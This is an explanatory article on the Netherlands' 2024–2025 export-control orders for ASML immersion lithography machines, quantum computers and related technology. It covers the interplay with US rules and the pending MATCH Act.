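# The Netherlands' 2024–2025 expansion of export controls on chipmaking equipment and quantum technology

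## How Dutch licensing of chipmaking equipment worked before September 2024

Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain machines out of the European Union. They matter beyond the Netherlands because of ASML, a company in Veldhoven whose lithography machines print the circuits on the world's most advanced chips. The government decides on each application separately, so a licence requirement is not a ban. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the government extended the requirement three times: to two older ASML models, to quantum computers and other emerging technology, and to measurement, inspection and other chipmaking equipment. All three orders followed a legal route that the Netherlands had already used for chipmaking machines in 2023. The first order also dealt with an American rule from October 2023 that had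 put some of ASML's exports under US licensing.

### The machines

A lithography machine is a kind of projector. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light shines through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive silicon wafer, and the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Chipmakers repeat this process layer by layer to build a chip.

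The machines differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, because shorter wavelengths print smaller features. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines relevant to the Dutch orders use laser light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, a technology that ASML's *Light and lasers* describes as unique to the company. Because most materials absorb EUV light, ASML replaced the lenses with mirrors in a vacuum.

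Immersion is a way of getting more out of DUV light. The machine projects the light through a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the water raised the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus, to 1.35, where dry machines could not get past 1. A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, ties these quantities together. With the constant that the Dutch orders use, it reads:

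smallest printable feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

For an immersion machine, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A dry machine using the same light cannot get below 48 nanometres. The Dutch orders do not mention water, but their 45-nanometre threshold separates immersion machines from dry ones.

The other number in the orders is overlay, which is how accurately a new layer lines up with the one beneath it. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting for the trade magazine Bits&Chips on a talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis, gives the example of a chip with sixty layers. If two layers are slightly misaligned, their features touch over a smaller area, which raises resistance and makes the chip slower and less energy-efficient. Overlay matters even more when a chipmaker splits one layer over several exposures, which lets DUV machines make finer patterns than a single exposure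 allows. In one of ASML's overlay tests, called dedicated chuck overlay, the machine prints 49 marks in one exposure field, prints the next layer on top, and compares the two sets of positions with a sensor. The same machine prints both layers, so the result describes that machine alone. Raaijmakers reports that the overlay error fell from 3 nanometres on the 2010 NXT:1950i platform to 1.4 nanometres on the later NXT:2000i.

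Chipmakers still need DUV machines alongside EUV. Raaijmakers explains that the most advanced factories print the first layers with EUV, the following ones with DUV immersion, and the least critical with dry or older machines. A factory without EUV has to print every layer with the other machines.

The encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* lists ASML as the only company producing and selling EUV systems for chip production as of 2025, though Reuters reported in December of that year that China had a prototype of its own. A chipmaker that cannot get an EUV machine from the Netherlands has therefore had no other supplier. In a letter to the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the Dutch government called the country's role in the chip supply chain crucial and unique, referring to machines for other production steps as well as lithography.

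### From the EU list to a ministerial order

Dutch licensing started from Regulation 2021/821, which the European Union (2021) adopted to govern dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Annex I lists the items that need an export licence in every member state. The Staatsblad's *Tijdelijk uitvoeringsbesluit herziening Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2021) traces the list to four international groupings that also include countries outside the EU: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. These groupings revise their lists each year, and the European Commission copies the changes into Annex I. In an explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel* (2024), the Dutch trade minister described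 the annex as a pure copy, to which neither the Commission nor the member states were adding anything at that time. A new type of machine was thus added to Annex I only after the members of one of these groupings agreed to list it.

Article 9 of the regulation lets a single member state avoid this wait by banning the export of an item missing from Annex I, or requiring a licence for it, on grounds of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights. Other member states do not have to copy the resulting national control list, but it can still affect their exporters. Under Article 10, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*, an exporter elsewhere in the EU needs a licence for a listed item once its own country's authorities have told it that the item may be put to a use of concern.

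The government announced the plan in a letter to parliament of 8 March 2023, Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), and gave speed as its reason for this approach. EPP Europe's *Netherlands to restrict semiconductor exports to China* (2023) quotes the letter as saying that national security required oversight of the technology "with the greatest of speed".

Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree, the Dutch government's *Besluit strategische goederen* (2024), lets a minister use this European permission. By ministerial order, the minister can forbid the export of dual-use goods outside Annex I or require a licence for it, on the same grounds of public security and human rights. The decree rests on the General Customs Act, and breaking its rules is an economic offence. Because the statute, the decree and the penalties already exist, the minister can control another machine by signing an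 order and publishing it in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, with a technical annex. The annex describes machines by what they can do, in nanometres and degrees Celsius, and names no manufacturer or country.

### Applying for a licence

Under the first order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the exporter applies to the director-general of Customs for a licence, which the Minister for Foreign Trade issues. For a lithography machine, the exporter is ASML, not the customer. The exporter must name the destination, the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. Only goods leaving the EU's customs territory count as exports, so a machine sent from Veldhoven to a factory in Germany needs no licence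 under the order.

When a member of parliament asked why her March letter had not mentioned China, Liesje Schreinemacher (2023), the trade minister at the time, answered that Dutch policy is country-neutral. She said the government assesses each case on factors including the product's properties, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. "Country-neutral" therefore describes the list more than the decisions, since ASML needs a licence for a listed machine whether it goes to Taiwan or Shanghai, but the minister still considers the destination when deciding. The EU regulation adds the risk of diversion to another user, human rights, and wider foreign and security policy.

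An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user for up to two years, while a global licence can cover several items, countries and users, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can revoke it if the exporter supplied wrong or incomplete information or broke the conditions, or on the broad ground of national foreign and security policy. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* that the government had partly revoked a licence for shipping two advanced immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in 2023. The revocation affected a small number of customers in China. ASML did not give the government's reason.

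### The order of June 2023

The minister published the first order on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the listed equipment is used to develop and produce chips with an advanced architecture, which can contribute to advanced weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore wanted to check end users and end uses beforehand. The note also mentions other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies but does not specify them.

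Lithography was only part of it. The annex also covered:

- pellicles for EUV (the thin films that protect a mask from dust) and the equipment for making them;
- machines for atomic layer deposition, which build up a film a fraction of an atomic layer at a time, where they deposit certain metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below;
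- machines that fill the very narrow gaps between metal lines with insulating material.

Related software, technology and specially designed parts needed a licence too.

The annex covered two groups of lithography machines. The first was all machines using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. The second was machines using light of 193 nanometres or longer that had both a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less and a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. All of ASML's immersion machines with an aperture of 1.35 meet the feature-size limit, so overlay decided which of them needed a licence from the minister. The NXT:2000i, with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres, needed one. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives an overlay of 1.6 nanometres or less for the NXT:1980Di, a version of the 1980i, so that machine did not need one.

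The same day, ASML confirmed to investors in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, that sales of EUV systems were already restricted, and that the Dutch government did not control its other machines. ASML could still export the older 1970i and 1980i without a Dutch licence. The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, from a very small number of companies.

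### The American rule of October 2023

The two older models did not stay unrestricted for long. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released new controls on chipmaking equipment, most of which took effect on 17 November. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) listed immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, as the Dutch annex did, but also those above 1.50 and up to 2.40, a range that includes the 1970i and 1980i. Unlike the Dutch order, it applied only when the destination was Macau or one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia.

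The United States can require a licence for a machine that a Dutch company ships from the Netherlands if the machine contains enough controlled American parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US export law applies to a foreign-made product when its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, known as the de minimis level. That level is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries.

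Section 734.4(a)(3), which the October rule added, sets the level at zero when three conditions hold:

1. The machine falls in the band between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres.
2. The machine is destined for the development or production of advanced logic chips, roughly those of the 16/14-nanometre generation and beyond.
3. The country from which the machine was first exported does not have it on an export control list.

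For example, a 1980i bound for a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre logic chips in December 2023 would have met all three conditions. Its overlay was within the band, the factory made a covered type of chip, and the Dutch list, which stopped at 1.50 nanometres, did not include the machine. Any amount of controlled American content would therefore have brought it under US law. If the same machine had been going to a factory for older types of chip, the ordinary 25 per cent level would have applied. This fits ASML's understanding, in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), that the rule would affect a limited number of Chinese factories.

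The rule caused some alarm in The Hague. A headline in the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad said the Netherlands had lost control over exports of ASML machines to China. On 24 October, the Christian Democrat member Amhaouch (2023) raised this with the minister in *Mondelinge vragen van het lid Amhaouch*, asking whether a single American screw in a Dutch product now let the United States stop its export (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Going by the rule's text, that is nearly right, but only for this class of machine and this use, and only if the screw is an item that the US controls. Sterling (2024), in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, reported for Reuters that ASML struggled to keep up with separate licensing requirements in the two countries.

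Companies commenting on the 2022 US controls had also raised a commercial objection to such rules, warning that foreign manufacturers would design American components out of their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had narrowed its controls to limit these effects, and that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch had likewise introduced their controls without waiting for Annex I to be updated.

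Under the third condition, the zero level does not apply if the exporting country has an equivalent control of its own, and the ordinary percentages apply instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a US control is then unnecessary. Section 734.4(a)(3) requires only that the other country list the machine, regardless of how often it refuses a licence. In a footnote to the section, the bureau notes that Japan added immersion lithography equipment to its control list, for all regions, in July 2023. The Netherlands had listed only its more advanced immersion machines. To take back licensing decisions on the 1970i and 1980i from Washington under this provision, it had to extend its own annex from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres.

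It did so in the first of three further orders. The gazette, the Staatscourant, published the first two as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) and *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024).

- **6 September 2024:** ASML's 1970i and 1980i immersion machines.
- **18 October 2024:** quantum computers and other emerging technology, in force from 1 December 2024.
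- **15 January 2025:** measurement, inspection and other chipmaking equipment.

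## The September 2024 licence requirement for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines

Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, signed the order covering the 1970i and 1980i on 2 September 2024. The gazette published it on 6 September, and it took effect the next day. It replaced the technical annex of the 2023 order with a new annex that added a class of lithography machine under the code 3B801.f.6.

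### The new entry

According to the text in the Staatscourant, a machine falls under 3B801.f.6 if it meets three conditions:

- its light source has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more;
- its smallest printable feature is 45 nanometres or less;
- its maximum dedicated chuck overlay is above 1.50 nanometres and no higher than 2.40.

The feature-size condition and its formula are the same as in the 2023 order. ASML's immersion machines all meet the condition, at about 36 nanometres. By the formula, any 193-nanometre machine with a numerical aperture above roughly 1.07 meets it, which excludes dry machines.

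Overlay therefore determines which entry, if any, covers an immersion machine. ASML has confirmed that the 1970i needs a licence under the new rule, so its overlay falls within the new band. The much older 1950i platform, with an overlay of 3 nanometres, falls outside it.

| Machine | Dedicated chuck overlay | Entry | Dutch licence needed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 3B801.f.5 | 1 September 2023 |
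| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm or less | 3B801.f.6 | 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:1970i | between 1.50 and 2.40 nm | 3B801.f.6 | 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:1950i | 3 nm | none | not needed |

The overlay limits are the same as the American ones of October 2023, but the Dutch entry covers every destination outside the EU and every kind of chip. The American rule covered a Dutch-made machine within these limits, whatever its share of American parts, only if it was going to a factory for advanced logic chips in China or another listed destination.

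### From Washington to The Hague

The immediate effect was administrative. On the day of publication, ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government" for licences to ship the two models. It cited section 734.4(a)(3), the US provision that stops applying once the exporting country adds the machine to its own control list. In *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, van Gerven (2024) wrote that ASML could again send all its licence forms to one address.

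For some customers, though, the order created a licence requirement where there had been none. Before 7 September 2024, a 1980i bound for a Chinese factory that makes older types of chip needed no Dutch licence, and it needed an American one only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. After that date it needed a Dutch licence regardless of its American content, and so did a 1980i bound for Taiwan or the United States.

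In the order's explanatory note, Klever still expected little extra work, estimating nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. She put the administrative cost to business at a one-off €15,000–24,000 plus €15,000–25,000 a year. These sums cover the work of applying, but not any sales lost if a licence is refused. One licence can cover several deliveries, so the number of applications is a poor guide to the number of machines.

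The 2024 order gave companies one day to prepare, compared with two months for the 2023 order. Klever kept the notice short to spare the industry "considerable disadvantages" (translated from the Dutch note), which she did not specify. The most likely one is that ASML had to keep applying to Washington for licences to make some shipments until the Dutch listing took effect.

### Spare parts, software and technology

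The entry for the machines also covers parts and accessories that a manufacturer designed specially for them, but not ordinary parts such as screws. Two companion entries, 3D806 and 3E806, cover specially designed software and the technology needed to develop, produce or use the machines. Because "use" is included, the controls also affect machines that customers already own. If a Chinese factory bought a 1980i in 2022, when no Dutch licence was necessary, ASML now needs a licence to send the factory a specially designed replacement part or a software update from the Netherlands.

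Bloomberg had reported in late August 2024 that the Netherlands was planning new curbs on ASML's business in China. Members of parliament asked Klever whether she meant to let the existing licences for spare parts lapse. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), dated 4 October, she confirmed to a member for the pro-European party Volt that the order controlled servicing of the older machines by covering the parts, software and technology needed for it. She added that a licence requirement does not mean the government will stop granting licences.

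Two MPs from the governing liberal party, the VVD, asked how many licences for parts were in force for machines in China and how many would expire that year. Klever declined to answer, writing in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024) that the government does not comment on individual licences for specific destinations. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Netherlands applies the rule to China. Klever said in the same answers that the policy controls exports and does not restrict them.

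Later sales figures are loosely consistent with that claim. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. But that period begins before the order, and the total does not separate the 1970i and 1980i from other models.

### Security, paperwork or pressure

Klever, ASML and the Chinese government each described the order differently. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," Klever said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). She argued that buyers can combine these machines with technology from other countries to make advanced chips, which can play a key role in advanced military applications.

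Evidence supports the technical part of this argument. According to IO+, Chinese engineers have made advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on older DUV equipment by exposing each wafer several times. The process costs more and yields fewer working chips.

The timing is harder to explain on security grounds alone. Multiple exposure was already known in June 2023, when the government left the 1970i and 1980i off its list. Klever told parliament that the government had since come to see the older machines as relevant to advanced chips, but she gave no example of what had changed its mind. She also did not explain why the relevant range should end at 2.40 nanometres, the same limit as the American range.

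ASML called the order "a technical change" that would harmonise licensing, and expected no effect on its financial outlook. That description is fair for shipments to advanced Chinese factories, which had needed an American licence and now needed a Dutch one, but it leaves out the customers for whom the requirement was new. It also explains little about the government's motives. The forecast suggests that ASML did not expect the Dutch government to refuse many sales.

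In a statement that van Gerven quotes from Reuters, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of continuing to "coerce certain countries" into tighter controls to maintain its global hegemony. Volt's member asked Klever whether the Americans had applied pressure, whether the government had negotiated, and whether it had received any promises in return. She refused to discuss the content of talks with foreign partners, citing confidentiality, but said that the Netherlands was in intensive contact with other countries, including the United States, and that each country ultimately makes its own decision.

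The minister's refusal is weak evidence of coercion, because she gave the same answer about talks with other EU governments and the European Commission. The American rule is better evidence, because the Netherlands could take these decisions back from Washington only by listing the machines, and it copied the American overlay limits to do so. The rule's design made this American influence hard to resist. But section 734.4(a)(3) did not oblige the Netherlands to refuse any licence, and the minister could still approve a sale that Washington would have blocked.

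### What the MATCH Act would change

In December 2026, the US Congress was considering a bill to take away that freedom, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version with support from both parties.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law:

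1. The Commerce and State Departments immediately begin talks with allied countries that make the relevant equipment.
2. Within 60 days, they give Congress a list of the equipment and the factories that the law covers.
3. Within 150 days, they certify whether each ally has adopted controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally has not, and the departments certify that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm US security, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on that country's equipment.

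The Dutch licence requirement would not pass the test in step 3, because the Netherlands decides case by case. Under the Senate text, an ally must both require a licence and have a policy of denying it for sales to any destination in a "country of concern", a group that includes China. The text exempts existing factories whose owners are headquartered outside those countries, so a foreign chipmaker's plant in China could still receive machines.

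The bill would also give Washington a broad legal basis for acting alone. It would cover foreign products with any American content, as well as products containing chips presumably designed or made with controlled American technology. In 2024 the Netherlands could avoid the zero threshold for American content by putting a machine on its list. To avoid it under the Senate text, the Netherlands would also have to refuse the exports.

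The bill's restrictions on servicing vary by version. The Senate text would require a licence to service equipment at the covered Chinese factories, with a policy of denying applications. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists those factories as all the plants of five Chinese companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei.

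Baumgartner then narrowed the House bill after industry objected. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), his substitute dropped a countrywide ban on certain etching tools and the policy of denying servicing licences, but kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. Either version would stop Chinese-owned factories from getting the 1970i and 1980i, but under the House substitute ASML might still get permission to maintain the machines already in those factories.

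### The arguments over the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that American controls leave gaps as long as allies do not match them, and that China exploits those gaps (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that endorsed the bill, emphasizes servicing. It argues that DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, so ending servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

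ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen (not the member of parliament who questioned Klever), argued in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, relayed his remarks from Reuters in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Critics cited by IO+ make a similar point about maintenance, saying that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have, thought to number more than 300.

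ASML has a commercial interest in this argument. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Moolenaar and ASML both expect China to try to replace the company, but they disagree about whether continued sales delay that or speed it up. Neither has offered evidence that would settle the question.

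China provided 26 to 36 per cent of ASML's revenue over the past three years, or €27 billion in total, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). ASML expects the share to be about 20 per cent in 2026. The usual estimate of the possible loss from servicing alone is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, while IO+ estimates that a total of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk.

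The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may export. In June 2026 the new trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson later called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, adds that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass.

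Four days later, at a meeting of EU trade ministers, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Germany has a direct stake, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had accused ASML of letting one of its most sophisticated machines reach China, which ASML denied.

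In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore breach Chinese law if it stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines because of American law.

### The bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). The bill's chances improved in November. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) attributes this to a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, which weakened the influence of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had until then been an effective opponent of strict enforcement in Washington.

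Supporters now want to attach the bill to the annual defence act so that it would not need a separate vote. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that Congress aims to pass the package before its year-end recess. The Dutch parliament has written to Congress asking it to reconsider (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over how strictly to enforce it, and President Trump has so far tried to stay on good terms with Beijing. ASML would then depend on Trump and later presidents choosing not to enforce it strictly.

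## The October 2024 order on quantum computers and its adoption into EU law

The October 2024 order required a licence to export quantum computers, the equipment that keeps them running, and other technologies ranging from AI processors to metal 3D printers. It did not cover lithography machines. Reinette Klever signed it on 11 October, the gazette published it on 18 October, and it took effect on 1 December. It lasted less than a year because the EU added the items it covered to its common control list in November 2025.

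### Which quantum computers need a licence

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two until someone measures them. It calculates by applying operations called gates. One basic gate, the controlled-NOT or C-NOT, acts on two qubits and flips the second only if the first is 1. Qubits are fragile, so every gate has a small chance of going wrong, called the gate error. With a gate error of 0.1 per cent, a run of 1,000 gates has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a fault.

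The entry for quantum computers, 4A906, pairs the number of qubits with a maximum C-NOT error. The text in the Staatscourant sets out eight bands:

| Working physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error |

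Suppose a Dutch company builds a machine with 150 working qubits and an average C-NOT error of 0.2 per cent. At that size, the entry covers only machines with an error of 0.1 per cent or less, so this machine needs no licence under it. If the company adds 50 qubits of the same quality, the limit rises to 0.2 per cent and the machine needs a licence.

Only qubits that the operator can calibrate, set, manipulate and read out count towards the total, and two-qubit gates must be possible between any pair of them. The order counts physical qubits, not logical ones, which are groups of physical qubits that correct each other's errors. This is probably why the permitted error rises with the size of the machine, since many error-prone qubits can do the same work as fewer accurate ones.

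The order's explanatory note does not say why the first band starts at 34 qubits. Describing the state of 34 qubits exactly takes 2³⁴ numbers, or about 17 billion, which fit in roughly 275 gigabytes of memory. A large conventional server can hold that much, so it can still simulate the smallest quantum computers the entry covers.

Annealing machines are exempt whatever their size. An annealer starts in a simple state and changes slowly, without running a sequence of gates, until it settles into a low-energy state that represents the answer, usually to an optimisation problem. Annealers can have thousands of qubits, so without the exemption the last band could have covered them based on qubit count alone.

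### Coolers, amplifiers and pure silicon

Few companies sell complete quantum computers, but many more make the parts. The entry therefore also covers chips that hold qubits, and control and measurement components, if the manufacturer designed them specially for a listed computer. Other entries apply to supporting equipment by its performance:

- **Cooling systems** that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below, a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, for more than 48 hours. Many kinds of qubit work only at such temperatures. A certain class of pulse-tube cooler, which reaches about 4 kelvin, also needs a licence.
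- **Parametric amplifiers** that work below 1 kelvin and add almost no noise. Engineers use them to read the very weak microwave signals that come from some types of qubit.
- **Cryogenic chips** that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, so that control electronics can sit close to the qubits, and equipment for testing wafers at the same temperatures.
- **Isotopically pure silicon and germanium.** Natural silicon contains some silicon-29, whose nucleus is slightly magnetic and can disturb a nearby qubit. The order covers silicon in which isotopes other than silicon-28 or silicon-30 make up less than 0.08 per cent.

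A laboratory can use the same cooler for physics experiments unrelated to computing. Exporting the cooler still requires a licence, and the government considers the buyer's purpose only when deciding on the application.

### AI processors and other technologies

The order's best-known item outside quantum technology is the AI processor. It measures such chips by total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The order gives the example of a chip with two processing units, each performing 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

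2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

This chip exceeds the threshold of 6,000. The Dutch order covered such a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large AI models on many chips at once, which makes fast connections almost as important as fast arithmetic. Computers containing a covered chip also needed a licence, so the order applied to a distributor sending AI servers from Rotterdam to a customer outside the EU, wherever the chips came from.

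The order also covered several chipmaking items: masks for EUV lithography, certain etching machines, and the technology for making transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, a design for the most advanced chips. It listed electron microscopes that can image a finished chip in enough detail to reconstruct its design, and the software that reconstructs the design from those images. Outside electronics, it covered metal 3D printers that monitor and correct the printing process as it runs, and the technology for coatings that protect ceramic composites above 1,100 °C.

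### Who has to apply

In a letter to parliament on the day of publication, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, Klever (2024) wrote that the order would affect a small number of Dutch companies, which the government had briefed beforehand. The explanatory note estimated that there would be four licence applications at first and 25 a year after that, costing businesses €22,000 to €29,000 a year.

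The estimate is low partly because Klever issued a general licence at the same time. The *Nationale Algemene Uitvoervergunning NL900* (Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp, 2024) allowed companies to send any item in the order to a fixed group of friendly countries without applying for each shipment. An exporter had to register two weeks before first using the licence, mention it in the customs declaration and keep records for seven years. It could not use the licence if it knew, or the authorities had told it, that the goods might be used for a prohibited purpose such as making weapons of mass destruction.

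The Dutch government's annual report on export controls, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, lists the destinations: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (including Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea and Taiwan, the largest and third-largest destinations for Dutch dual-use exports in 2024, are not on the list. A company could ship a quantum computer to Canada after registering once but needed the government's approval to sell one to South Korea, although Klever described the order as country-neutral.

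For comparison with the 25 applications, the same report lists 855 dual-use licences that the Netherlands granted in 2024, worth €34 billion, and 13 applications that it refused. Those figures are weak evidence of how strictly the country treats quantum technology, since the order was in force only for the last month of the year.

Universities had a partial exemption. The order adopted the general notes of the EU list, which exempt published information and basic scientific research from controls on technology (technical knowledge). The EU defines basic research as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a specific practical goal. This distinction is hard to apply in a field where many physicists are trying to build a working computer. The exemption does not cover hardware, so a Dutch group that sends a listed amplifier to colleagues in Singapore needs a licence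 even if the two groups plan to publish everything they measure.

### Why the Netherlands did not wait for the EU

By 2024 the usual way to add items to the EU control list, through agreement in the international export-control groupings, had largely stopped working. The groupings decide by consensus, and according to a European Commission white paper of January 2024, some non-EU countries were vetoing proposals that all 27 member states supported.

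Members of the Dutch parliament asked which groupings had this problem. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the government answered that it was worst in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The government would not name the countries responsible because the negotiations are confidential. The law firm Hogan Lovells states in *EU updates dual-use control list* that Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

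European governments responded by writing their own lists. Spain, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Finland already had lists when the white paper appeared, and France followed by May 2024. Hogan Lovells also lists Italy, Germany and Sweden. In her explanatory note, Klever argued that the Netherlands needed to restore a level playing field as soon as possible because other EU countries had already taken similar steps.

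On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a matching rule, which uses the same number, 4A906, for quantum computers. The rule exempts exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This gave allies a reason to adopt them, because their laboratories and companies could then buy listed American equipment more easily. The American rule of October 2023 on lithography had given countries a different reason to list the same items as the United States, because those that did stayed in charge of their own exports.

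Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Unveil a Measure That Curbs Exports of Quantum Technology* (2024) mentioned American pressure on the Netherlands. Pressure may have played a part, but the evidence is weaker here than for the controls on the 1970i and 1980i. Several European countries had introduced controls before the American rule came out, although their lists did not all cover the same technology. The matching entry numbers suggest that the governments had agreed on a common text outside the formal groupings. The Dutch annual report says that countries were informally discussing controls on new technologies, without naming them.

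### The trouble with national lists

A trader could get around a national control list because most dual-use goods can move within the EU without a licence. If the Netherlands lists a cryogenic cooler and another member state does not, the trader could buy it in Delft, move it to the other country and export it from there.

Article 10 of the EU regulation is supposed to close this gap by letting other member states apply the Dutch list. But it binds only exporters that the authorities have notified, so officials may have to find and inform every possible exporter one by one. It also does not require governments to announce whether they will apply each other's lists. The Commission warned that dishonest exporters could seek out the country with the weakest rules. In May 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that it knew of no such case, but agreed that the risk would grow with the number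 of national lists.

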